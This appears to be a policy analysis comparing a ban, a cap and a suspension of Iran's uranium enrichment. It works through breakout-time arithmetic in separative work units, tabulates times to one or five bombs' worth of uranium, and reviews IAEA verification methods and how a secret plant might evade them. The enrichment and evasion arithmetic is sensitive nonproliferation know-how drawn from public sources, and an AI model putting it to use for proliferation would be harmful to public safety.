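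Without a stockpile, Iran would have to start a breach from natural uranium or from the small amount of enriched material in the plant that day. But it could breach the deal by no longer making fuel and letting the enriched gas accumulate, and how fast it could then enrich uranium would depend on how many centrifuges it had. A ban on stockpiles therefore also requires a cap on enrichment capacity. Albusaidi's remark that enrichment no longer mattered is true only if the plant is small.

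### Fuel from abroad

Witkoff responded to the Iranian plan by offering free fuel for Iran's research reactors. Iran refused, calling the offer "an assault on our dignity", and he took the refusal as a sign that "all they really wanted to do was enrich". He had not explained how the United States would fulfil this offer. Supplying American fuel would require a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Congress could block, and fuelling a reactor that others had built might raise technical and liability problems.

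Iran has long experience of undelivered fuel, so a promise from one government is a poor guarantee of supply. The fuel bank in Kazakhstan is meant to be a more reliable one. The investor Warren Buffett and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, contributed $50 million to it, and the IAEA owns the uranium. According to the Arms Control Association (2015), the agency planned to acquire material it could release without the supplier country's consent. The bank reached its full stock of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in December 2019, enough, according to the IAEA, for one full core or three reloads of a 1,000-megawatt reactor.

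The IAEA fuel bank would not fully secure Iran's fuel supply. According to the IAEA, the bank is a last resort for power plants whose supply has failed in exceptional circumstances, so it would not cover the research reactor in Tehran. It holds uranium, which would still have to be made into fuel assemblies for Bushehr. World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium* notes that a buyer must also have a safeguards agreement in force and be in good standing under the NPT. Iran would probably not qualify today, given the IAEA board's finding against it in June 2025. Russia keeps its own 120-ton reserve at Angarsk, according to Rosatom's *LEU bank in Kazakhstan approved*, but Russia already supplies Bushehr, so that reserve would not protect Iran in a dispute with Moscow.

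A store of finished fuel inside Iran would be more convincing, because no supplier could withhold it. But Witkoff distrusted the store Iran already had, which was 45.5 kg of 20% uranium in fuel assemblies for the Tehran reactor, enough for seven or eight years. He told reporters that it was a "false pretense" for stockpiling, although the IAEA had been reporting the fuel openly and it was too little for a bomb. If Washington wants Iran to rely on imported fuel, it will have to accept such reserves and write them into the agreement.

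### Letting both sides claim success

In February 2026, Omani and Qatari mediators told the American and Iranian governments that any deal had to let both claim victory, according to Axios' *Trump's Iran options* (2026). A suspension does this most easily, because an American president could say that Iran was not enriching, while Iran could say that it had only paused exercising its right to enrich.

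A regional plant can also let both governments say they kept their positions, if its location or ownership can be described in two ways. Omani and Saudi officials discussed an island in the Persian Gulf, where Iran could say it was still enriching and the United States could say the enrichment was not on Iranian soil. Iranian negotiators then planned to suggest Kish or Qeshm. Both islands belong to Iran, so the United States could not have truthfully made that claim. It would have had to cite the plant's ownership instead, and say that a group of countries was enriching rather than Iran.

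The other two arrangements are more one-sided. Allowing enrichment without a stockpile preserves Iran's principle, but Washington would have to replace its demand for "zero enrichment" with "zero stockpiling". Supplying Iran with fuel preserves only Washington's principle, unless it is combined with a suspension of enrichment.

Such ambiguity can work when governments explain the same arrangement differently, but not for long when they expect it to lead to different outcomes. The 2013 interim agreement survived the dispute over Iran's right to enrich because both sides expected the final deal to include enrichment. The Paris Agreement of 2004 left open whether a final deal would include enrichment, and it collapsed within nine months.

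The 2026 memorandum did not define "status quo," so present duties were also unclear. *How the MOU’s “Nuclear Status Quo” Negates a Good Iran Deal*, from the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), urged Washington to treat any enrichment-related activity around the bombed plants as a violation. It also warned that Tehran might interpret the phrase as permission to continue work at undeclared sites.

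Like the Paris text, a twenty-year suspension would postpone the dispute without settling it. The delay would be much longer, though, and both governments' aims might have changed by 2046. To avoid a breakdown like the one in 2005, the parties would have to agree at the start on how enrichment could resume. That is the one clause they could not word to suit both, because it would have to specify whether Iran needs American permission.

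## How close to a bomb each option leaves Iran

Breakout time can be used to compare a cap, a suspension and a ban, and much of Washington judged the JCPOA by it in 2015. The official estimate was at least a year for the deal's first decade, a figure that the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) repeats. The estimate covers only Iran's declared plants, and anyone can check it because its inputs are public.

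### Checking the official year

At 193 SWU per kilogram, one significant quantity (27.8 kg at 90%) takes about 5,400 SWU from natural uranium, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste. If each of the JCPOA's 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges does 0.9 SWU a year, then:

5,060 × 0.9 = about 4,550 SWU a year

5,400 ÷ 4,550 = about 1.2 years, or 14 months

Iran could have saved time by starting with its permitted 300 kg of gas, which would have yielded 7.6 kg at 90% using about 530 SWU. Making the other 20.2 kg from natural uranium would have required about 3,900 SWU. The total of about 4,400 SWU would have taken just under 12 months, so the official estimate holds on these inputs.

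The least certain figure in the calculation is how much enrichment work an IR-1 centrifuge does. *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Heinonen, 2015), by a former IAEA deputy director-general for safeguards, put it at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) uses 0.8, based on production at Natanz before 2016. Heinonen's range gives a breakout time of ten and a half to 14 months. If Iran left 0.4% uranium-235 in the waste instead of 0.3%, the plant would need a third more natural uranium but would finish in about ten months.

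The amount of material needed for a bomb is also disputed. Iran Watch assumes 28% less than the IAEA's figure, which would cut the year to about eight months. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* replies that a government risking so much on its first bomb would want to be sure it worked, and so would not use less material. That seems right for a first bomb, though it is a guess about how cautious Iran would be.

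Before the deal was final, Heinonen doubted the official estimate that Iran would need a year to break out. Press reports in March 2015 suggested that Iran would keep about 6,500 centrifuges, and he calculated that with 500 kg of low-enriched gas it could break out in seven to eight months. The negotiators then settled on fewer centrifuges and less gas, which removed most of the discrepancy. Even using his highest figure for the IR-1 centrifuge's enrichment output, breakout under the final limits would take ten and a half months.

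Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, raised a different objection in *The New York Times*. He called it "laughable" to assume that Iran would leave its roughly 14,000 stored centrifuges idle during a breakout. Brookings agreed that Iran would use them but said installation would take time. In its fastest year, Iran installed about 6,000, or 500 a month. If it matched that rate from the first day and none broke, it would have one significant quantity after about eight months, which is about a third less than the one-year estimate. Brookings added that inspectors would quickly notice the work, but a government that is openly breaking out has already accepted that it will be detected.

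### The same calculation for other cases

The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) reports that before the interim deal of November 2013, Iran had more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges running and the official estimate of its breakout time was two to three months. The Washington Institute lists 7,154 kg of uranium at 3.67% and 196 kg at 19.75%. These figures apparently give the weight of the gas, which is about two-thirds uranium. Starting from the 3.67% material, 10,000 centrifuges would need 2.6 months, which matches the official estimate.

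The Arms Control Association attributes that short estimate largely to the near-20% stock. But if Iran had started with that stock, it would have needed only about 520 SWU, or three weeks of enrichment. The official figure seems either to include several weeks for rearranging the plant or to be based on Iran mainly using its reactor-grade uranium.

By mid-2025 Iran had very little enrichment work left to reach weapons-grade uranium. Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes about 2.2 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram of product if the waste stays at 20%, or about 62 SWU for a significant quantity. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that the main plants at Natanz and Fordow could do about 130 SWU a day, so in theory they could have produced that amount in half a day. The Congressional Research Service reports that in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it would take "probably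 less than one week". Setting up would have taken most of that week.

Under a ban, Iran would have no declared enrichment plant to use for a breakout, so the comparable danger is a secret plant. Iran Watch models a small hall of 1,044 advanced centrifuges that could do about 4,600 SWU a year, roughly as much as the 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges the JCPOA allowed. Nobody has shown that such a hall exists. But the IAEA stopped monitoring centrifuge production in 2021, and Iran Watch calculates that if Iran then made 10% more advanced centrifuges than it installed, it had over 1,300 to spare.

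The table counts one significant quantity of uranium as a bomb. The times are based on the assumption that all machines run at full output from the first day, with waste at 0.3% uranium-235, or at 20% where the plant starts from 60% uranium. An IR-1 centrifuge provides 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year, and the more advanced IR-6 provides 6.6. The hidden hall scenario comes from Iran Watch, and the times do not include building the hall.

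| Case | Starting uranium | Capacity (SWU a year) | Work for one bomb (SWU) | Time for one | Time for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCPOA cap, no stock | Natural | 4,550 | 5,400 | 14 months | 5.9 years |
| JCPOA cap, permitted stock | 300 kg of gas at 3.67%, then natural | 4,550 | 4,400 | 12 months | 5.7 years |
| The same, with 5,060 IR-6s | 300 kg of gas at 3.67%, then natural | 33,400 | 4,400 | 7 weeks | 9 months |
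| JCPOA cap, permitted stock, plus hidden hall | 300 kg of gas at 3.67%, then natural | 9,200 | 4,400 | 6 months | 2.8 years |
| Programme of 2013 | 3.67% | 9,000 | 1,900 | 2.6 months | 13 months |
| Programme of mid-2025 | 60% | 47,200 | 62 | Half a day | 2.4 days |
| Ban, 60% stock left, hidden hall | 60% | 4,600 | 62 | 5 days | 3.5 weeks |
| Ban, only HEU removed, hidden hall | 5% | 4,600 | 1,500 | 4 months | 20 months |
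| Ban, all enriched uranium removed, hidden hall | Natural | 4,600 | 5,400 | 14 months | 5.8 years |
| Ban, all enriched uranium removed, no hidden machines | Natural | None | 5,400 | Iran must first build a plant | Iran must first build a plant |

A suspension resembles a ban while it lasts, except that Iran might also have stored machines to reinstall.

### Why the stockpile matters most

Between the JCPOA and mid-2025, Iran's breakout time fell from a year to less than a week because it had acquired about ten times as much enrichment capacity and a large stock of 60% uranium. With the added capacity but only the permitted 300 kg of gas, Iran would have needed about five weeks, compared with five days if it had the 60% stock but only its 5,060 IR-1s.

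Whether a deal bans enrichment or caps it is therefore a poor guide to how close Iran would be to a bomb. If Iran had a small secret enrichment hall, it would be five days from a significant quantity under a ban that left the 60% stock in place, but about six months away under a cap that removed the stock, even with the permitted plant running too.

Advocates of zero enrichment can fairly answer that this compares a careless ban with a careful cap. If both remove the highly enriched uranium and nearly all the rest, and Iran has the same secret hall, it needs 14 months under the ban and six under the cap. If it has no secret machines, it needs a year under the cap, while under the ban it would have to build a plant first. A ban that Iran obeyed would therefore give other governments more time. In the example with the secret hall, the ban adds about eight months, and removing the enriched uranium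 adds nearly 14.

Iran's low-enriched uranium matters too, though public argument has concentrated on the 60% stock. The IAEA estimated that just before the June 2025 attack Iran also had 6,024.4 kg of uranium enriched to up to 5%, enough for about 11 significant quantities if enriched further. If Iran gave up only its highly enriched uranium, a hidden enrichment hall could still produce one significant quantity in four months. Diluting the 60% material to reactor grade and keeping it in Iran, as Davenport proposes, would have a similar effect, lengthening the time needed from days to four or five months. Lengthening it to 14 months would require all the enriched uranium to leave the country or be converted into something much harder to enrich.

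The stock also determines how worrying a partial recovery would be. After the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, suggested that Iran could have "a few cascades" of centrifuges enriching uranium within months. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* considered that possible but expected a return to prewar capacity to take much time and money. A single cascade of about 170 IR-6s could do roughly 1,100 SWU a year. It would need about three weeks to make a significant quantity from 60% uranium and nearly five years from natural uranium, so Iran would not need its prewar capacity if the stock were intact.

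### What better machines change

Centrifuge quality matters most when Iran has little enriched uranium, because most of the enrichment work remains. Replacing the JCPOA's 5,060 IR-1s with IR-6s would have cut the breakout time from a year to seven weeks without exceeding a limit on the number of centrifuges. This is why the deal also limited the type of centrifuge.

Estimates for the advanced machines are less reliable than for the IR-1, which has a long public record. Iran claims about 10 SWU a year for the IR-6. Lincy and Milhollin use 6.6, the minimum needed to supply the enriched uranium that Iran was using at Fordow in 2022. They assume 4 for the older IR-2m, and the Washington Institute gives 3 to 5. A 25% error in these figures would shift a 14-month estimate by several months but a five-day estimate by only a day or two.

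Supporters and critics of the JCPOA disagreed about when advanced centrifuges would begin to shorten the one-year breakout time. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* projected that limits on these machines would keep Iran's total capacity unchanged in years 11 to 13. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), which had seen the confidential enrichment plan obtained by the Associated Press, calculated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13, rather than the six it had earlier expected. With the permitted 300 kg of gas, four months implies a capacity of about 13,000 SWU a year, nearly three times that of the original plant. The Institute's estimate deserves more weight because it was based on the plan.

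### How many bombs the 60% stock represents

The IAEA estimates that the 60% stock is enough for about ten bombs. It counts 42 kg as one bomb's worth because that amount contains 25 kg of uranium-235, The Jerusalem Post reports. Recovering nearly all of that uranium-235 would require more enrichment work. If Iran left the waste at 20% to save time, it would need about 49 kg per bomb and could make nine. Iran Watch estimates that a slightly smaller stock is enough for 12 because it assumes each bomb needs less material. Published totals differ mainly because of such assumptions, rather than disagreement over how much uranium Iran had.

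Some analysts argue that Iran had no breakout time left once it held uranium enriched to 60%. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* made this claim when the stock reached 43.1 kg, slightly more than one significant quantity. The claim holds if breakout requires only uranium that could be used in an explosive, but the usual definition requires weapons-grade uranium.

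Netanyahu took nearly the opposite view in August 2025, saying that Iran still had about 400 kg of enriched uranium but that this was not enough on its own to produce nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Ambiguity at a Decision Point* (2025) from the Israeli research institute INSS. He had a reason to play down the stock, because the war he had just fought had left it in Iran. INSS thought Iran's remaining capabilities could in principle allow it to enrich the material to 90% at a secret site.

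### From enriched uranium to a weapon

Breakout time ends when Iran has enough uranium for a bomb, usually still as a gas. Iran would then have to turn the gas into metal, make the metal into parts, assemble them into a working device and, to use a missile, mount the device on one. In 2020 the Arms Control Association cited former American officials who thought this would take about a year. It also cited a leaked Israeli assessment that Iran could have the uranium in six months but would need about two years to build a bomb. Henderson reports in *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* that expert opinion ranges from expecting two years to thinking Iran may already have done most of the work.

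These periods can overlap. Lincy and Milhollin note that Iran could make the other components while it was still enriching uranium, in laboratories small enough to escape notice. Any work done in advance would shorten the wait after breakout. In mid-2024, American intelligence agencies dropped their long-standing statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device.

Before the war of June 2025, those agencies thought Iran could produce the uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. Enrichment would have taken less than a week, so nearly all of that time was for making the weapon. After the strikes, the agencies raised their estimate to between nine months and a year. Two more months of war in 2026 did not change the estimate, although Israel hit several more nuclear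 sites. The 2025 strikes disabled thousands of centrifuges but added only about six months, probably because Iran still had its 60% enriched uranium.

One bomb is also an odd goal. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argues that Iran could not convince others it had a bomb without testing one, and that a test would use up its only weapon and expose its plans. The Arms Control Association and Brookings also consider a rush to build a single bomb unlikely. The gap between the options is much wider if the goal is five bombs. The JCPOA's plant would have needed nearly six years, during which Iran might have had to withstand sanctions or bombing, while a hidden hall using the 60% stock would need less than four weeks. Judging the JCPOA by the time needed for one bomb therefore understated its effect, at least while its limits lasted.

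### Whether a year was long enough

Supporters of the JCPOA wanted a year so that other governments could detect a breach and respond. If Iran did not try to hide a breach, Heinonen expected inspectors to notice within two weeks and the IAEA's board to need another week or two. If Iran tried to hide it, laboratory results from swabs would take at least two months, and repeat samples and arguments with Tehran at least another month. On the terms reported in March 2015, he thought this would leave only three or four months to act.

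A full year would leave about eight months on the same schedule. That is enough time to impose sanctions or prepare an attack, though perhaps not for the sanctions to work. It is far more than Iran's programme allowed in 2025. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month (IAEA, 2025), which is too slow if Iran can finish enriching it in less than a week.

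Iran broke the deal's limits gradually, after Washington had left the deal, and told the IAEA in advance. It never made the sudden dash for a bomb that the one-year breakout time was meant to guard against. By December 2020 its breakout time had fallen to three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). By March 2022 American officials put it at as little as a week. Other governments had well over two years of warning but could not agree with Iran on how to reverse the change. Heinonen had warned in 2015 of this slow build-up of enriched uranium, which he called "creep-out". A longer breakout time would have helped only if those governments had known how they would respond to each step.

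Returning to the same limits would no longer restore the full year. The Congressional Research Service cites State Department officials who said that Iran's breakout time would have been less than a year if it had resumed its obligations under the deal, because it had learned to run more sophisticated centrifuges. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence official, said in 2021 that without this experience Iran would probably have used less efficient machines in a breakout. The experience would also shorten the time Iran needed under a ban. Davenport believes Iran could rebuild quickly even after complete dismantlement.

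David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, partly disagrees. In 2026 he accepted that bombs cannot remove knowledge but, referring to Israel's killing of nuclear scientists, said that "know-how certainly can be destroyed", according to Ynet. He was talking about the know-how needed to build a working bomb. Far more people in Iran have experience running centrifuges, so the killings probably did less damage to the country's ability to enrich.

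### Whether breakout is the right measure

FPRI rejects breakout time as a measure, calling it "convenient shorthand" but not a meaningful threshold in a real attempt to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association was milder in 2020, writing that lengthening breakout time was worthwhile but that the figure measures Iran's capability, not its intentions. Iran later spent more than three years within about a week of being able to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, without producing any such uranium, which supports that view. The Association also warned that a short breakout time could become a justification for a military strike, which would set the programme back only temporarily and might make Iran want a bomb more.

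Crisis Group objects that the measure directs attention to the wrong places. It notes that American intelligence agencies have long expected Iran to use a secret plant if it decides to build a bomb, and that North Korea, Iraq, Syria and Libya all worked in secret. Lincy and Milhollin add that no country has rushed to build a bomb by diverting inspected sites or material, probably because doing so would risk discovery before the country had a weapon and invite an attack on those sites.

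The possibility of a secret plant is a good reason not to judge a deal by its declared plants alone. But whether a small secret plant would need five days or 14 months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb still depends on what the deal does with Iran's known stock. Nobody can say how many centrifuges Iran has outside its known plants. In 2015 Heinonen wanted the IAEA to count every centrifuge in the country as a starting point for any deal. Ten years later the agency reported that it had lost track of how many Iran had made and would not be able to reconstruct the record.

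## Whether a ban or a limit is easier to verify

Iran could build a secret enrichment plant under either a ban or a limit, so it matters which would make the plant easier for other governments to find. Michael Singh, who worked on Middle East policy in George W. Bush's White House, argued for a ban in *The Case for Zero Enrichment in Iran*, published by the Arms Control Association soon after the interim agreement of November 2013. He wrote that a country allowed to enrich uranium can also mine, convert and store it and build centrifuges, and that inspectors have to check every step for diversion. If Iran imported its fuel instead, he argued, any of this work, "if detected, would serve as an early warning" of a secret programme.

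In June 2025 the Arms Control Association favoured a limit over a ban. It wanted a small enrichment programme with daily access for inspectors, instruments that report enrichment levels in real time, and the Additional Protocol in force. Iran had said it would accept intrusive monitoring if a deal respected what it regards as its nuclear rights. If it gave up its enrichment plants under threat, it might allow much less monitoring.

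### Seeing a trace and recognising it

Singh and the Association are concerned with different probabilities. Suppose p is the chance that some trace of a secret plant reaches inspectors or a foreign intelligence service, and q is the chance that they then recognise it as a violation. The chance of catching the plant is p × q. Singh argues that a ban raises q, because no lawful programme could explain the trace. His phrase "if detected" leaves out p, which worries supporters of a cap. Nobody has measured either probability, but to use invented numbers, if a ban raised q from 0.5 to 0.9 and lost access cut p from 0.6 to 0.3, the chance of discovery would fall from 30% to 27%.

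Singh is right about q. When negotiators published the outline of the JCPOA, JINSA pointed out that permitted research makes it harder for inspectors to tell allowed work from banned work. The outline barred Iran from enrichment research at Fordow but let it spin other elements in centrifuges there, so inspectors would have had to judge whether work with another gas was helping Iran learn to enrich uranium better.

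His argument also gets stronger as the permitted industry grows. At full output, the plant the JCPOA allowed would have taken in about 8 tonnes of natural uranium a year, containing 57 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA expects measurements at an enrichment plant to be off by about 0.2%, which here is roughly 0.1 kg. Twenty power reactors, about the number Araghchi spoke of in 2025, would need about 3,600 tonnes a year, and the same percentage error would be about 50 kg of uranium-235, twice a significant quantity. Inspectors at such a plant could not rule out a diversion by accounting alone, a problem that a small cap largely avoids.

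### What inspectors did under the JCPOA

The newest tool was the online enrichment monitor at Natanz. According to the IAEA, a detector on the outside of a pipe measures the uranium-235 in the gas by its gamma rays, while pressure and temperature sensors are used to measure the total uranium. A computer calculates the enrichment level from the two. Inspectors had previously sent samples to Austria and waited three weeks or more for a result. The monitor could detect a rise above 3.67% almost at once, but only in the pipes that had a detector.

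The European Union's *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments* contains most of the other measures. Inspectors could enter the Natanz enrichment halls every day, and Iran agreed to approve a pool of 130 to 150 of them. They used seals and cameras to check that surplus centrifuges stayed in storage unless Iran needed one to replace a broken machine. Some seals could send an electronic signal if anyone opened them.

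Inspectors also numbered and counted centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints in some rotors. No centrifuge works without a rotor, so the count gave an upper limit on how many machines Iran could have. Iran had to declare the equipment that shapes these parts and let the IAEA monitor it continuously. The monitoring could reveal that Iran was making parts for an undeclared plant, if Iran had declared every workshop.

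A secret plant also needs uranium. Inspectors followed uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills make from ore, to check that all of it reached the conversion plant at Isfahan. To supply a secret plant, Iran would have had to divert material from a monitored site, smuggle some in, or secretly run a mine, a mill and a conversion plant as well. The deal also set up a procurement channel for imported equipment. Foreign companies needed the UN Security Council's approval to sell Iran listed nuclear goods and ordinary industrial goods with nuclear uses, so an order outside the channel was a warning sign. The IAEA or the seller's government could check where the goods ended up.

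The deal added a deadline for resolving IAEA requests to visit places Iran had not declared. The IAEA first had to explain its suspicion and ask for clarification, which had no time limit. Once it requested access, it and Iran had 14 days to agree on terms. If they failed, the eight members of the deal's Joint Commission had 7 days to advise on a solution, and Iran had 3 more to carry it out, for a total of 24 days from the request. Five votes were enough to approve the advice, so the United States, the three European countries and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

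Whether 24 days is quick enough depends on Iran's stockpile. If Iran had only natural uranium, 24 days would be quick enough to catch the hidden hall that Iran Watch describes, but with the 60% stock, Iran could finish enriching before inspectors arrived. Iran could also use the time to clean a site, though the particles found at its old undeclared sites suggest that uranium is hard to remove completely.

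### Which methods a ban would still need

| Method | What it can reveal | Use under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Online enrichment monitor | Enrichment above the agreed level at a declared plant | None once the plant has closed |
| Seals and cameras | Removal of stored centrifuges or uranium | Essential for anything Iran keeps, and during dismantlement |
| Rotor counts | Parts for an undeclared plant | A complete first count, then checks that production has stopped |
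| Ore tracking | Uranium diverted before enrichment | The same as under a cap if Iran still mines, otherwise checks that mines are idle |
| Procurement channel | Purchases for an undeclared plant | Still necessary, because reactors and ordinary factories buy some of the same goods |
| Access deadlines | Undeclared plants and workshops | Essential, because a secret site would be the main remaining danger |

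A ban would spare inspectors the work of monitoring a running enrichment plant, but they would still have to look for hidden sites, which was the harder part of their job. It would therefore save less effort than one would expect from such a clear rule. Albright (2015) told a House committee that the 2013 interim deal had strengthened monitoring at declared sites but "did little" to help the IAEA find covert ones. That weakens the claim that inspectors' daily presence at Natanz protects against a secret plant.

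The Arms Control Association drew a similar conclusion about a pause in enrichment. Its paper *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks*, written during the 2026 negotiations, called for unhindered access and deadlines for Iranian replies alongside a moratorium of several years. The association wanted inspectors to establish first whether Iran had moved enriched uranium to a covert site.

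Neither a ban nor a limit on enrichment would help inspectors much in detecting weapon design work. The JCPOA forbade Iran to simulate nuclear explosions on a computer, for instance, but someone could do that in an ordinary office without any uranium.

### Iraq, North Korea and Fordow

In the 1980s Iraq was under ordinary safeguards, which allowed it to enrich uranium if it declared the work. That rule was looser than either a ban or a cap like the JCPOA's. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and checked the material Iraq had declared. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi engineers were developing electromagnetic separators, an old alternative to centrifuges. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, a defector described the separators, and inspectors photographed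 lorries carrying the equipment away.

The Carnegie Endowment (2015) ranks Iraq's and North Korea's violations of safeguards as the most serious before Iran's. It says the IAEA responded by drawing up the Additional Protocol, and also began to rely less on routine accounting for declared material and more on analysis of a country's whole nuclear profile. Iraq's secret programme is therefore a poor argument against a limit on enrichment today, because inspectors could now ask to enter an undeclared building next to a declared one.

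Violations can be hard to identify even under a total ban on enrichment, because a suspicious purchase may be innocent and it takes inspectors on the ground to find out. The Security Council prohibited all enrichment in Iraq from 1991, and inspectors left in 1998. By 2002, American officials were citing Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes as evidence of a revived centrifuge programme, but the tubes were for rockets.

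North Korea promised in a 1992 declaration with South Korea not to have an enrichment plant, and its 1994 agreement with the United States referred to that declaration. But the IAEA's inspectors were there to monitor a freeze on plutonium production at Yongbyon, and nobody was inspecting for centrifuges. American intelligence agencies noticed purchases of centrifuge equipment, and in October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about them. The purchases served as a warning, as Singh would expect, but the Americans did not know where any plant was. The freeze then collapsed, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December.

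North Korea's enrichment plant at Yongbyon became public under a total ban only because the government chose to show it. By 2010 the Security Council had ordered North Korea to abandon its entire nuclear programme, and inspectors had been gone since April 2009. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed a group of American visitors a hall with what they said were 2,000 centrifuges. One visitor, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought North Korea must have developed the technology elsewhere first, because the hall had gone up so quickly.

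If a government openly ignores a ban on enrichment, a secret plant is no easier to detect than it would be under a cap. Iran built Fordow while the Security Council's order to suspend enrichment was in force. Iran was also under ordinary safeguards, but it had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006. Western intelligence services found the site, not the inspectors who regularly visited Natanz. The Council's order made every Iranian centrifuge a violation, but Iran was openly running thousands of them at Natanz, so a purchase for Fordow looked like any other.

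Albright (2014) told a Senate committee that after Iran was caught, Russia became much more critical of it and damaging sanctions became easier to create. He thought fear of getting caught again might stop Iran from relying entirely on a secret plant.

Inspectors did better at Fordow after Iran had declared it. According to Crisis Group, the IAEA told its members in early 2023 that Iran had substantially changed how the plant made highly enriched uranium without telling the agency first. Inspectors also found traces of uranium enriched to about 84%. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran called this an accident, suffered no major consequences, and later expelled several inspectors. The newspaper warned that Iran could spend months debating whether a violation was a mistake. A ban would shorten that debate, because Iran could hardly call any enrichment an accident at a plant that was supposed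 to be closed.

Nobody has found a secret enrichment plant that Iran ran while the JCPOA's full monitoring was in force. This is weak evidence that a cap can be verified, because the monitoring lasted only about five years and a well-hidden plant would also have gone unfound.

### Whether Iran would cooperate with a ban

Iran accepted wider inspections for more than two years while enriching little or no uranium, although supporters of a cap sometimes treat such cooperation as a benefit that only a cap can bring. The IAEA dates Iran's first period under the Additional Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006, almost exactly when Iran had suspended enrichment under its agreements with the Europeans. Iran ended the arrangement when the IAEA's board sent its case to the Security Council.

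Under the JCPOA, Iran again gave wider access, this time while it was enriching, and withdrew it in February 2021 after losing the sanctions relief. In both periods, access seems to have depended more on what Iran expected in return than on whether it was enriching. A ban that Iran accepted in exchange for real benefits might therefore come with good inspections. But the 2003 suspension was temporary, so it is weak evidence of how Iran would treat a permanent ban.

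Monitoring instruments also depend on Iran's consent. In April 2022 the IAEA installed cameras at a new workshop for centrifuge parts, but Iran said it would withhold the recordings until the parties agreed to restore the JCPOA (Gambrell, 2022, *UN Watchdog Installs New Cameras At Iran Centrifuge Workshop*). That June, Iran shut off the online enrichment monitor's cameras and a flow meter, according to Crisis Group. Regular visits leave a gap too, since the IAEA might not promptly detect a breakout lasting a week or less if Iran delayed its inspectors, as Albright and colleagues warned in November 2024.

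### Inspections in late 2026

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran after the bombing of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. Grossi told the board on 19 November that he still wanted "more engagement" to restore full inspections (IAEA, 2025). The next day the board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement.

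The agency halted verification again when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. Since then its inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, on 1–3 June and 12–15 September. The European Union complained in September that there had been no inspections in the reporting period between those visits. Bushehr uses imported fuel and is probably the site that worries other governments least. Ten of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities are outside Bushehr and escaped damage in June 2025, so bomb damage cannot be the whole reason for keeping inspectors out.

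Iran says monitoring cannot proceed because of the threat of further attack. The IAEA circulated its latest report on 13 November, and the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) quotes Iran as blaming "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president. Iran also objected to a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the agency to protect confidential data. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring was blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

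The worry about confidentiality is understandable, because an inspector's report on where the uranium is could also help someone bomb it. The US threat to destroy whatever Iran rebuilds therefore makes it harder to learn whether Iran is rebuilding. But the safeguards agreement remains in force, and the IAEA insists that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents a return. The IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures".

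Nobody outside Iran can confirm the amount, form or location of the highly enriched uranium. When the IAEA last had information about it, the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, which would weigh about 650 kg without its containers, light enough for a single lorry. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but inspectors have not seen it for almost a year and a half. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the uninspected enrichment plant was in the Isfahan tunnels, where the IAEA thinks Iran stored the uranium.

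The June memorandum would not have closed this gap quickly, because it set no date for inspectors to return, as Small Wars Journal's *Trust, Then Verify Later* (2026) points out. Inspectors would have to find and measure the material before they could supervise its dilution.

### Declaring zero without inspectors

Without inspectors, other governments cannot rely on Iran's statement in late 2025 that it had stopped enriching. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western governments regret that the IAEA has been unable to verify the halt that the restored Security Council resolutions require. The statement may well be true of Natanz and Fordow, given the destruction there. But satellite images of lorries at a tunnel entrance cannot show whether centrifuges are spinning inside.

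Even without inspectors, a formal promise of zero enrichment would have some value. It would give inspectors a claim to test when they returned, and a single photograph of a working cascade would show that Iran had broken it. The promise would raise q, as defined above, but not p. A cap without inspectors would be worse, because the same photograph might show a permitted cascade.

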